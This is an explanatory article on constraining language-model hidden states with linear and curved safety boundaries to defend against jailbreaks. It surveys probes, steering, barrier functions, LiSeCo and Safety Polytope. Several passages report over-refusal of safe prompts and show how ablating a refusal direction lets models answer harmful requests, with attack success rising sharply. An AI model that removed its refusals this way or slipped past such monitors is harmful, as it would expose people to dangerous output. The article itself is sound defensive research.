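# Nonlinear constraints on the hidden states of language models

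## Hidden states, steering and safe regions

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can change what the model writes by changing these numbers during the computation, without changing the weights, the parameters fixed by training. One method is to define a safe region of hidden states and move any state that falls outside it back in. The simplest region has a flat boundary, described by a single linear inequality. A nonlinear constraint has a curved boundary, and researchers disagree about whether the curve helps.

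Most of this work defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers write to get harmful answers from a model that would normally refuse. Two methods are central to it. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduced Safety Polytope, which bounds the safe region with several flat sides. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduced BarrierSteer, which learns curved boundaries and enforces them with a tool from control theory.

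### From a prompt to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, a list of numbers from a table that it learned in training, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of work on model internals, describe each layer as two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

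h(after the layer) = h(before) + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state, h, is the vector at one token position after one layer. Each layer adds to this vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore gives 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. Treating the 4,096 numbers in one state as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space lets us speak of directions, regions and boundaries.

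Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the model predicts the next token from the last position, the only one with access to the whole text. After the final layer, the model rescales the hidden state at that position, multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and computes a hidden state for it at every layer.

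Changing a hidden state in a middle layer changes the input to the remaining layers, which shifts the probabilities for the next token. According to a proposition in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions, and the attention blocks at later positions draw on the states at earlier ones. An edit at layer 20 therefore reaches every layer above it, at the same position and at every later one. At those later positions, the states at layer 20 and below stay the same unless the edit has led the model to pick a different token.

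Two papers help explain why edits are made in the middle layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, examined eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found three phases. Roughly the first fifth of the layers sets up candidate tokens, the next three fifths narrow them down, and the last fifth puts the top candidate into the form that the output step needs. In the first phase, the eventual token was the leading candidate at only 20 to 35% of positions. A very early edit therefore comes before the model has settled much, and a very late one comes after most of the narrowing. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a similar practical reason for editing at layer 40 of the model it studies, because classifiers could already recognise the behaviour of interest there and half the network remained to act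 on the change.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a score, for example the probability that an answer is harmful. The linear kind has the form

p = σ(w·h − c)

where w holds one weight per coordinate, w·h multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, c is a number, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score passes one half exactly where w·h exceeds c, which means that a linear probe cuts the space in two along a flat boundary. A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network in place of w·h, and its boundary can bend.

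In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of probe on hidden states from a middle layer, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the hidden states, but their training labels are often coarser than those states. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic run a linear probe at every token, but their labels cover whole exchanges. They correct for this in training so that the harmless opening words of a harmful answer don't count as harmful too.

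A probe leaves the hidden state alone. Steering changes it, and the plainest way to steer is to add a fixed vector. To find one, researchers collect hidden states from two contrasting sets of prompts, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with prompts that a model ought to decline and harmless ones, and obtains a refusal direction. The difference is a steering vector, r, and the edit is

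h′ = h + αr

where α sets the size of the push and whether it goes with r or against it. (Work on barrier functions uses the letter α for a different number, the steering strength, which sets how hard a rule pushes an unsafe state back.)

Directional ablation uses the same r but takes it out:

h′ = h − r(r·h)/(r·r)

The ratio (r·h)/(r·r) measures how many copies of r the state contains, and the ablation formula subtracts that many. For example, if h = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0), addition with α = 1 gives (5, 4). Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero whatever its original value. Here r·h is 6 and r·r is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 copies of r and gives (0, 4).

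Addition moves every state by the same distance in the same direction, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect on the text depends on the original state and on how later layers process the change. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Ablation adjusts the distance for each state, but it moves every state onto the same flat surface through the origin, and the result may not resemble any state the network would produce by itself. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

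### Safe sets and barrier functions

A safe set is the region of hidden-state space that a constraint allows. The usual way to write one down is with a barrier function b, which takes a hidden state and returns a single number:

b(h) ≥ 0 inside the safe set, and b(h) < 0 outside it

The boundary of the safe set is where b(h) = 0. For a linear constraint, w·h ≤ c, the barrier function is b(h) = c − w·h, and the safe set is a halfspace, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A simple curved example is b(h) = R² − ‖h − m‖², where ‖h − m‖ is the distance from h to a chosen centre m. The safe set is then a ball of radius R around m. Safe hidden states are unlikely to form a ball, and in practice b is a neural network that researchers fit to labelled examples.

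If a probe gives unsafe states high scores, subtracting its score from a threshold gives a barrier function b. Tran and colleagues use three names for one learned function: a classifier when it sorts states into safe and unsafe, a constraint when it controls generation, and a barrier function when it enters the control rule. The sign of b alone determines whether a state is in the safe set, so b and 10b describe the same region. A steering rule, however, may use the size of b to set how far to move and the slope of b to set the direction. A function that sorts states well can still have slopes that give a poor steering direction.

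A safe set contains vectors, but people care about whether the text is safe. If the learned function b misclassifies a state, even perfect enforcement keeps the model in the wrong region. Tran and colleagues therefore make their guarantees conditional on b capturing the intended safety property.

### Detecting, deciding and moving

Discussions of steering often conflate three steps: detecting an unsafe state, deciding to intervene, and choosing the new state. Distinguishing them is useful because a method can do one well and another badly.

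Kramár and colleagues describe a monitoring system that uses a probe to score requests and decides how to handle them, but does not change the model's hidden states. One version has two thresholds. It lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a separate language model, which it uses less than 10% of the time. Shifting the thresholds would change the decisions without changing the probe.

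At the other extreme, the experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds αv, its own steering vector v multiplied by a strength α, at every token position, without checking whether each hidden state needs to be changed. This is fine for testing whether a direction affects behaviour, but as a defence it changes harmless answers as well as harmful ones.

Several methods fall between these. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses separate condition and behaviour vectors. The method checks the condition once, in the first pass, and if it holds, adds the behaviour vector in every later pass. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists related methods, including SafeSwitch, which turns on refusal steering based on a probe of the model's internal states, and AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength for each input. The conditional method can detect the condition very accurately and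 still steer poorly, because it adds the same behaviour vector whatever the hidden state.

A constraint uses a single function, b, to detect an unsafe state, decide when to intervene and choose the new state. A negative b marks the state as unsafe, and the method intervenes only then. The new state must satisfy the constraint, or at least come closer to satisfying it, while staying near the old state. Chen and colleagues stress that as long as the hidden states already lie in the safe set, the model generates exactly the tokens it would have generated without the method.

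| Method | What triggers it | What happens to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Probe as a monitor | A score above a threshold | Nothing; the system blocks or escalates the request |
| Addition or ablation at every token | Nothing | The same formula applies each time |
| Conditional steering | A check on the prompt | A fixed vector goes in at each later token |
| Constraint | b(h) < 0 at the current token | It moves back towards the safe set |

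A constraint's side effects therefore depend on its false alarms. If b is negative on many harmless states, the constraint will disturb harmless answers much as an unconditional push does.

### Generation as a trajectory

Fix one layer, and follow the hidden state of the newest token as the model writes. At step t the state is hₜ. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and arrives at hₜ₊₁, and so on until the answer ends. The answer has traced a path through hidden-state space with one point per token. (Some authors use "trajectory" for a path up through the layers; this one runs from token to token.)

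Tran and colleagues treat the path as a dynamical system, which is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. Control theory is the study of how to keep such systems within bounds, say a robot away from a wall, through a correction u that the controller chooses at each moment. The standard form is

ḣ = f(h) + g(h)u

where ḣ is the velocity of the state, f(h) is how it would drift if left alone, and g(h) describes how the correction acts on it. For a language model the correction is the edit to the hidden state. The property that a control theorist wants is forward invariance: a trajectory that starts in the safe set never leaves it. A control barrier function is a barrier function for which some correction always keeps b from falling faster than a set rate, and that is the usual route to forward invariance.

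The equation fits language models only loosely, for two reasons. First, it describes smooth motion, while generation proceeds in discrete steps, so Tran and colleagues use the difference between successive states, hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as a stand-in for velocity. They claim only that this works locally, for one step. Second, hₜ alone does not determine the next state, which also depends on the sampled token and on all the earlier positions that the attention blocks draw on. Two answers could therefore pass through the same point and then diverge. Chen and colleagues start from a description that avoids the second problem. They treat generation as a decision process in which the state is the entire text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token appended. Their safe region, though, still consists of vectors that the model computes from the text.

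### How researchers measure the results

The main safety test is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a collection of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, with a standard procedure for attacking a model and judging its answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour, as judged by a classifier, so a better defence has a lower ASR. An adaptive attack is harder to withstand because the attacker optimises against the defended model and can look for gaps in the defence.

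A model that refuses every prompt has an ASR of zero but is useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests for over-refusal, which is the refusal of safe prompts. It contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The original Llama 2 chat model, with its default instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

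Two more tests check whether steering has damaged the model's general abilities. MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*) has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. GSM8K (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*) has about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems.

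Both tests are old for this field. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks no longer separate the top models reliably. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models have passed 90% on MMLU and that reports on recent models often omit it. The tests' age matters less here because the four models that Tran and colleagues steer score between 46% and 72% on MMLU before steering, which leaves plenty of room for scores to fall, and because the relevant comparison is between the same model with and without steering.

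## What a linear constraint can and cannot describe

A single linear constraint, w·h ≤ c, is the easiest rule to enforce on a hidden state, because an exact formula gives the smallest change that satisfies it. Whether this flat boundary can also separate safe states from unsafe ones depends on how the two groups are arranged in the space. Arrangements that no flat boundary can separate are easy to construct, but it is much harder to tell whether they occur in language models, partly because researchers often confuse the finding that safety involves several directions with the finding that its boundary is curved.

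### The smallest correction

Suppose a state breaks the constraint, so that w·h is greater than c, and we want to add the shortest vector that repairs it. Any vector splits into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles makes the change longer without affecting w·h, so the shortest repair has no such part. The new state is therefore h′ = h − sw for some number s, and

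w·h′ = w·h − s(w·w)

This must be at most c. The smallest s that achieves it is (w·h − c)/(w·w), which gives

h′ = h − [(w·h − c)/(w·w)]w

Projection onto a halfspace moves a hidden state h that violates the linear constraint to the nearest point on the flat boundary. A state that already satisfies the constraint stays where it is.

Take w = (3, 4), c = 5 and h = (3, 4). Then w·h = 25 and w·w = 25, so s = 20/25 = 0.8 and h moves 4 units to h′ = (0.6, 0.8). The new state meets the constraint exactly, since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The state (5, 0) breaks the constraint by less, with w·h = 15, so s = 0.4 and it moves 2 units to (3.8, −1.6). The state (1, 0) satisfies the constraint and doesn't move. A fixed steering vector would move all three states by the same amount.

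Directional ablation uses the same formula with c = 0, but it also moves states with negative w·h, which already satisfy the constraint.

### LiSeCo

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, turned this formula into a method for controlling text. They train a linear probe at each layer to predict an attribute such as toxicity, and the user chooses which scores to allow. If the probe has the form σ(w·h), keeping its score at or below p is the same as requiring

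w·h ≤ ln(p/(1 − p))

A limit of 0.5%, for example, corresponds to c ≈ −5.3. If the user also sets a lower limit, the allowed region is a band between two parallel boundaries. A state outside the band moves to the edge it has crossed.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, with a correction after every layer from about the eighth upwards. Ideally, LiSeCo would choose the corrections at all layers together to minimize their total size, but each correction changes what later layers compute, and no simple formula solves the joint problem. LiSeCo therefore solves each layer separately. The total change may not be the smallest possible, but every corrected state is still guaranteed to have a probe score within the chosen range.

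The guarantee applies to the text only if the probe correctly classifies every state the model can reach, and Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that this is rarely true. On validation data, their probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and a little over 80% for sentiment. Tighter limits steadily reduced toxic and negative text, but even the tightest limits did not eliminate it.

Control was almost complete when switching from English to Spanish, where the probes were nearly 100% accurate. But when the prompts were programming code, the average probability that Gemma's output was Spanish fell from 0.91 to 0.29, while Llama and Mistral stayed at about 0.89 and 0.93. Gemma often produced French or Portuguese instead. One likely reason is that a halfspace extends without limit, and a probe trained only on English and Spanish has not been trained to separate Spanish from French.

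### Where flat boundaries fail

In a simple hypothetical example, hidden states have only two coordinates, x and y. Safe states fill the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and four unsafe states lie at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2).

One linear constraint that keeps the whole disc can exclude at most two of the four points. It has to allow the origin, so c cannot be negative. If it excludes (2, 0), then w·h is positive there and negative at the opposite point, (−2, 0), which therefore remains allowed. The same is true of the other pair, so the constraint can exclude at most one point from each. For example, x + y ≤ 1.5 excludes (2, 0) and (0, 2) and keeps the disc, where x + y never exceeds about 1.41. Adding the parallel constraint x + y ≥ −1.5 excludes the other two points and leaves a band of the kind that LiSeCo uses.

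If we swap the labels, so that the four outer points are safe and the disc is unsafe, no number of linear constraints can describe the safe set. If two points satisfy w·h ≤ c, so does every point on the straight line between them, because the value of w·h there is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. The set of points that satisfy several linear constraints at once is therefore convex. Any convex set that contains the safe points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) also contains the origin, which lies halfway between them and is unsafe.

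A curved barrier function solves the problem:

b(h) = h·h − 2.25

At the four outer points, h·h is 4, so b is 1.75. In the disc, h·h is at most 1, so b is at most −1.25. The boundary is a circle of radius 1.5, and the safe set is the circle and everything outside it.

Linear constraints that a state must satisfy all at once can only describe a convex region, so they cannot sort the points correctly here. A curved function can, but so can the rule "x + y ≥ 1.5 or x + y ≤ −1.5", whose boundaries are both flat. The curved function also has a weakness, which is that its slope is zero at the origin, so it correctly marks that state as unsafe but gives no direction in which to move it.

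A similar arrangement could plausibly arise in a language model if topics that are safe separately can be harmful together. Let x measure how much a request is about poisons and y how much it is about revenge on a neighbour. A toxicology question at (2, 0) is safe, and so is a complaint about the neighbour at (0, 2). A request at (1, 1) mixes the two topics and may well be unsafe, but it lies halfway between the two safe requests.

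### Why a good linear fit can prove little

Whether a boundary is flat depends on the coordinates. If we give each point in the disc example a third coordinate, z = h·h, the disc has z ≤ 1 and the four outer points have z = 4. The plane z = 2.25 separates them, so the circular boundary becomes a linear constraint in three dimensions.

A transformer applies many nonlinear operations to the text before a probe reads the hidden state, so training may already have given "wants to poison the neighbour" a direction of its own. In that case, a flat boundary would be enough. The disc example shows that linear constraints can fail, but not that they fail on the hidden states models produce.

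A good linear fit is weaker evidence than it looks. With d coordinates, a linear probe has d weights and one threshold, or d + 1 adjustable numbers. For d + 1 labelled points in general position (in the plane, three points that do not lie on one line), we can require w·h − c to equal 1 at each unsafe point and −1 at each safe one. This gives d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution. The probe can therefore sort every point correctly whatever the labels are, even random ones.

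A line cannot always separate four points in the plane. If (±2, 0) are safe and (0, ±2) are unsafe, no line separates them, because both pairs have the origin as their midpoint. But in a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a linear probe can perfectly fit up to 4,097 examples in general position. The informative measure is therefore accuracy on examples not used in training. Even high accuracy on those examples shows only that a flat boundary works on similar prompts. It does not show whether a curved boundary would work better, or whether an attacker could find states on the wrong side.

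### The case for a single direction

Much of this field starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions in hidden-state space. On this view, the further a state extends along the "toxicity" direction, the more strongly toxicity is present. A threshold on that distance is a linear constraint.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a feature direction. A vector is a feature direction if, for some pair of texts, the second text's hidden state equals the first's plus a positive multiple of the vector, and the second text makes the feature more likely in the output. Because one such pair is enough, a feature can have many directions. The definition also places no condition on the shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe.

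The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average hidden state on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at several token positions. They used separate validation prompts to choose the most effective of the resulting vectors. Ablating this vector at every layer sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless ones.

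They also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights, and tested this on 159 HarmBench behaviours. The attack success rate for Qwen 7B rose from 7% to 79%. Llama-2 7B reached 80% without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) but only 23% with it. So at least with that prompt, removing the one direction left much of the refusal in place.

These experiments show that one direction can control a behaviour. A constraint also needs a boundary that sorts states correctly, so it matters how well a direction predicts behaviour. A single direction can do this well. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), a difference-of-averages direction predicted refusal on held-out prompts with an AUC of 0.996 to 0.998 in layers 50 to 55. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one.) However, the three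 prompt forms that the paper compares were already separable at layer 1, while the AUC for refusal did not pass 0.95 until layer 31. Two groups of states can therefore be easy to separate in a layer where the separation doesn't explain whether the model refuses.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, tested eight small models: four that generate text, with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and four encoders, which turn text into vectors without generating any. They chose one layer per model and task, trained linear probes on 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, and tested them on the remaining prompts in each dataset. The results are F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. For logistic regression on Llama-3.2-3B they were:

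| Material | F1 on held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 |
| Law | 0.98 |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 0.88 |
| Social media | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| ToxiGen, a set of implicit hate speech | 0.75 |

The hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 coordinates, so a linear probe could have fitted 500 training prompts under almost any labelling. The held-out scores are therefore more informative, and they are very good in several domains. But Ermellino and colleagues trained a separate probe for each domain and each language, so their "single direction" is one direction per dataset. Safety as a whole might still need a dozen directions. They also concede that a single direction does not fully capture subtle harm, and they suggest exploring nonlinear geometry.

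Their causal test is less convincing. They took states that the probe had correctly marked as unsafe, subtracted a multiple of the probe's weight vector w, and ran the same probe on the edited states. Nearly all of them flipped to "safe", while subtracting a random vector had almost no effect. Both results follow from arithmetic. Subtracting α times the unit vector along w lowers the probe's score by α‖w‖, while a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to w, so subtracting it barely changes the score. The edited states never went back into the language model, so the test cannot show that the model uses this direction.

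### Several directions do not make a curve

As of October 2026, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) still described the single-direction account as contested. Most challenges to it concern the number of directions, which is separate from the shape of the boundary. The square |x| ≤ 1.5, |y| ≤ 1.5 depends on two directions and has only flat sides, while the rule "x + y ≥ 1.5 or x + y ≤ −1.5" depends on one direction, yet no set of linear constraints can reproduce it. Evidence for several directions is therefore a reason to use more constraints, but not by itself a reason to use curved ones.

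To study what safety training changes, Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse difficult jailbreaks, which lowered the average harmfulness score of its answers from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map from the hidden states before training to those after it, and broke the map into perpendicular components. The largest component predicted refusal well in later layers. Smaller ones responded to narrower cues, including one at layer 14 that responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". Under one of their two training methods, a single component captured nearly all the change in the first ten layers, and the number of components needed peaked around layer 20. Because they fitted a linear map and set aside any change it didn't capture, they could not have detected a curve, only additional directions.

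Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by subtracting averages. They looked for sets of perpendicular vectors such that every mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They call the set of these mixtures a concept cone, which for two vectors is a quarter of a plane. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families all had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions controlled refusal less effectively as the dimension grew.

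These cones are convex and have flat sides, although the word "cone" may suggest a curved boundary. Each cone is a set of possible edits to a state and gives little direct information about which states are safe.

A second result from the same paper does involve nonlinearity. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two orthogonal refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear and mix the two. They then searched for directions that do not affect each other in this way, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together produced more successful jailbreaks than ablating the usual single direction, which is good evidence for more than one mechanism. However, the nonlinearity is in how the network processes an edit, and the boundary at any one layer could still be flat.

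*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* derived refusal directions from 11 kinds of prompt, including requests for help with crime, questions with missing information and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. The typical cosine similarity between two of the directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet strong steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, differing mainly in the style of the refusal. With each direction, Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones.

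The directions differed more clearly when they were ablated. Ablating most of the 11 turned fewer than a quarter of refusals of harmful prompts into answers. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of examples of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% of them into answers, depending on the model. Ablating one direction can therefore remove most refusals, provided that the direction is computed from varied enough examples.

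Other findings suggest that the number of directions depends on the behaviour and the model:

- *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that hidden states for over-refusals need substantially more components to account for 80% of their variation than those for refusals of harmful prompts. This may partly reflect how varied the harmless prompts are, since variation among states is not the same as the number of directions that drive refusal.
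- *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) ablated a refusal direction in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%.
- *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different token positions. A jailbreak can suppress the second while the first still marks the request as harmful.

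The last finding implies that two constraints meant to define a safe set, one built from examples of refusal and the other from examples of harm, may give different results on the prompts that matter most.

### Evidence for a curved boundary

Far fewer papers address curvature itself. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) conclude that refusal is nonlinear in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters and compressed the hidden states in three ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together. They scored how well the harmful and harmless instructions separated, on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation.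 Each model's best score fell between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA, between −0.60 and −0.73 with t-SNE, and between −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP.

This comparison does not establish that the boundary is curved. PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard the direction that separates the groups. If the safe and unsafe points form two long, thin, parallel strips, a straight line between the strips separates them perfectly, but the direction of greatest variation runs along them. If PCA keeps only that direction, the groups overlap completely. Methods that preserve neighbourhoods tend to pull the strips into two compact clusters and score much better. The score is also higher for tight clusters, even though a flat boundary can separate groups that are spread out. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not include a linear classifier. A fairer test would train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the same hidden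 states and compare them on new prompts, as later work on learned safety boundaries does.

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence because it varies only whether the edit is linear. It trains a nonlinear function to edit the hidden states that carry refusal, then repeats the training with the same objective and procedure but restricts the function to a linear map. The linear version was much less effective on both models tested, as measured by StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Moving the states along the relevant directions to the same target values was also much less effective than the nonlinear edit.

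Nonlinearity therefore helps change refusal, at least with this method. One possible reason is that real hidden states lie near a curved surface, and a straight push would move them off it. But the experiment compares ways of moving a state and doesn't test where the boundary lies, so a flat boundary could still sort the states correctly even if the best route across it is curved.

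## Several linear constraints at once: the safety polytope

Safety Polytope, or SaP, replaces the single flat boundary with several facets, and a state counts as safe only if it is on the safe side of all of them. Chen and colleagues fit the facets to labelled examples. Their argument for the region's shape is about safe policies and doesn't fully carry over to hidden states. SaP passes each hidden state through a small neural layer before checking the facets, so its boundary can bend, although later papers call the method linear.

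### Why safe policies form a convex region

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities that it gives to the next token after each possible text. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts limits on what a policy may cost on average. For a cost c_j with limit ξ_j, the requirement is

E[Σₜ γᵗ c_j(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ_j

Here sₜ is the text so far, aₜ is the next token, E is the average over all possible generations, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. One cost might measure violence, and another might measure breaches of privacy.

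Suppose that each cost is linear in a list of features, so that c_j(s, a) = w_j·f(s, a). Sums and averages preserve linearity, and the requirement becomes

w_j·F(π) ≤ ξ_j, where F(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)]

Each policy π now corresponds to a single point, F(π), and each limit is a linear constraint on that point. The points for the safe policies therefore lie in a polytope.

The argument comes from earlier work on grid worlds and simulated driving. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers unknown limits from the behavior of several agents that all respect them. If two policies are safe, then so is a policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose which of them to follow throughout. For example, if their expected costs are 2 and 8 and the limit is 10, a fair coin gives an expected cost of 5. The same holds for any weighted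 mixture of safe policies, so a few safe demonstrations are enough to show that the whole region between them is safe, and the method needs no unsafe examples. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, the demonstrations cannot guarantee the safety of any policy outside that region.

### From policies to single hidden states

SaP applies the same kind of constraint to one hidden state at a time, but only by analogy. The proof relies on mixing policies by a coin toss, which has no equivalent for hidden states. The point halfway between two policies is another policy that an agent could follow, but the vector halfway between two hidden states may correspond to no text at all, or to harmful text, as in the earlier example of a request that combines toxicology with a grudge against a neighbour.

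A limit on an average also does little to constrain single cases. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), fine-tuning that constrained only the expected cost still left about a third of the answers in each batch unsafe at the end of training, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. The paper's method prevents this offsetting by counting any cost below zero as zero, and it left only a few unsafe answers per batch.

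If every token satisfies w_j·f ≤ (1 − γ)ξ_j, however, the discounted total can't exceed ξ_j, because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Limiting each state is therefore a sufficient but stricter than necessary way to limit the total, provided the costs are linear in the features.

With finitely many states and actions, linearity can always be achieved by giving each state-action pair its own feature. For a language model, that would take a separate feature for every possible text and next token. SaP has 16,384 features, so linearity is a claim about what the network has learned, which only tests can support. SaP also learns from both safe and unsafe examples, placing its facets where they best separate the two groups, so the guarantee for the region between safe demonstrations does not apply to it.

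### Fitting the facets

SaP places the facets using a general classification method that encloses one class in a polytope and leaves the other outside. In *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits, news articles and malicious web addresses.

Let z be the vector of features that SaP computes from a hidden state, and let facet k require w_k·z ≤ c_k. The quantity w_k·z − c_k is then the amount by which z violates the facet, and it is negative if z satisfies it. Training adds up a loss over all examples:

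Safe example: Σₖ max(0, m + w_k·z − c_k)

Unsafe example: max(0, m − (w_a·z − c_a))

The margin m is a small positive number that keeps examples away from the boundary. A safe example has zero loss only if it satisfies every facet's constraint by at least m. An unsafe example needs to violate only one facet, a, which is normally the one it already violates most or comes closest to violating.

The disc from the earlier example shows why the two formulas differ. Its safe states fill the disc of radius 1, and its unsafe states are (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Take the four facets x ≤ 1.5, −x ≤ 1.5, y ≤ 1.5 and −y ≤ 1.5, with m = 0.5. The unsafe point (2, 0) violates the first facet by 0.5, so it has zero loss even though it satisfies the other three. No point can violate all four, since x cannot be both above 1.5 and below −1.5. The safe point (1, 0) satisfies every facet by at least 0.5 and also has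 zero loss. If (1.2, 0) were a safe example, it would satisfy the first facet by only 0.3, and its loss of 0.2 would push that facet outwards.

The hard part of training is assigning each unsafe example to the facet it should break. If we knew the assignments in advance, training would split into separate problems, one per facet, each with a single best solution. But the assignments depend on where the facets are, and the facets move during training. Kantchelian and colleagues compare the assignment step to clustering, which can also settle on a poor answer. In their experiments, ordinary gradient descent, which improves the facets in many small steps, tended to assign most examples to a few facets and leave the rest unused.

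Their remedy uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the examples are spread. If a share p_k of the unsafe examples goes to facet k, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ p_k log₂ p_k

With four facets, H is 2 when each takes a quarter of the examples and 0 when one takes them all. A split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gives about 0.24. Whenever H is below a chosen minimum, the method assigns an example to the highest-scoring facet among those that would raise H. This lowered the error rate from 3.69% to 2.82% on the news articles and from 0.46% to 0.38% on the digits. SaP's training also includes an entropy term that encourages balanced use of the facets.

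Those error rates come from a version with two polytopes, one around each class. Kantchelian and colleagues used two because a single polytope treats the classes differently. SaP uses one polytope, with the safe examples inside, so it assumes that safe states, once converted to features, are the ones that fit in a convex region.

### The concept encoder

The features come from a layer that Chen and colleagues call the concept encoder:

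z = ReLU(Ah + d)

The matrix A and the vector d are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output z has 16,384 coordinates, four times as many as a 4,096-dimensional hidden state. For a hidden state of that size, A has about 67 million entries, so the encoder is far larger than a linear probe. A sparsity penalty on the size of z pushes most of its coordinates to zero for any given state.

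The features are meant to separate ideas that the hidden state mixes together. If one feature responds to weapons and another to medical advice, a facet can put weight on the first and ignore the second. But the features may not separate this cleanly, because the penalty favors having few active features whether or not a person could name what they represent.

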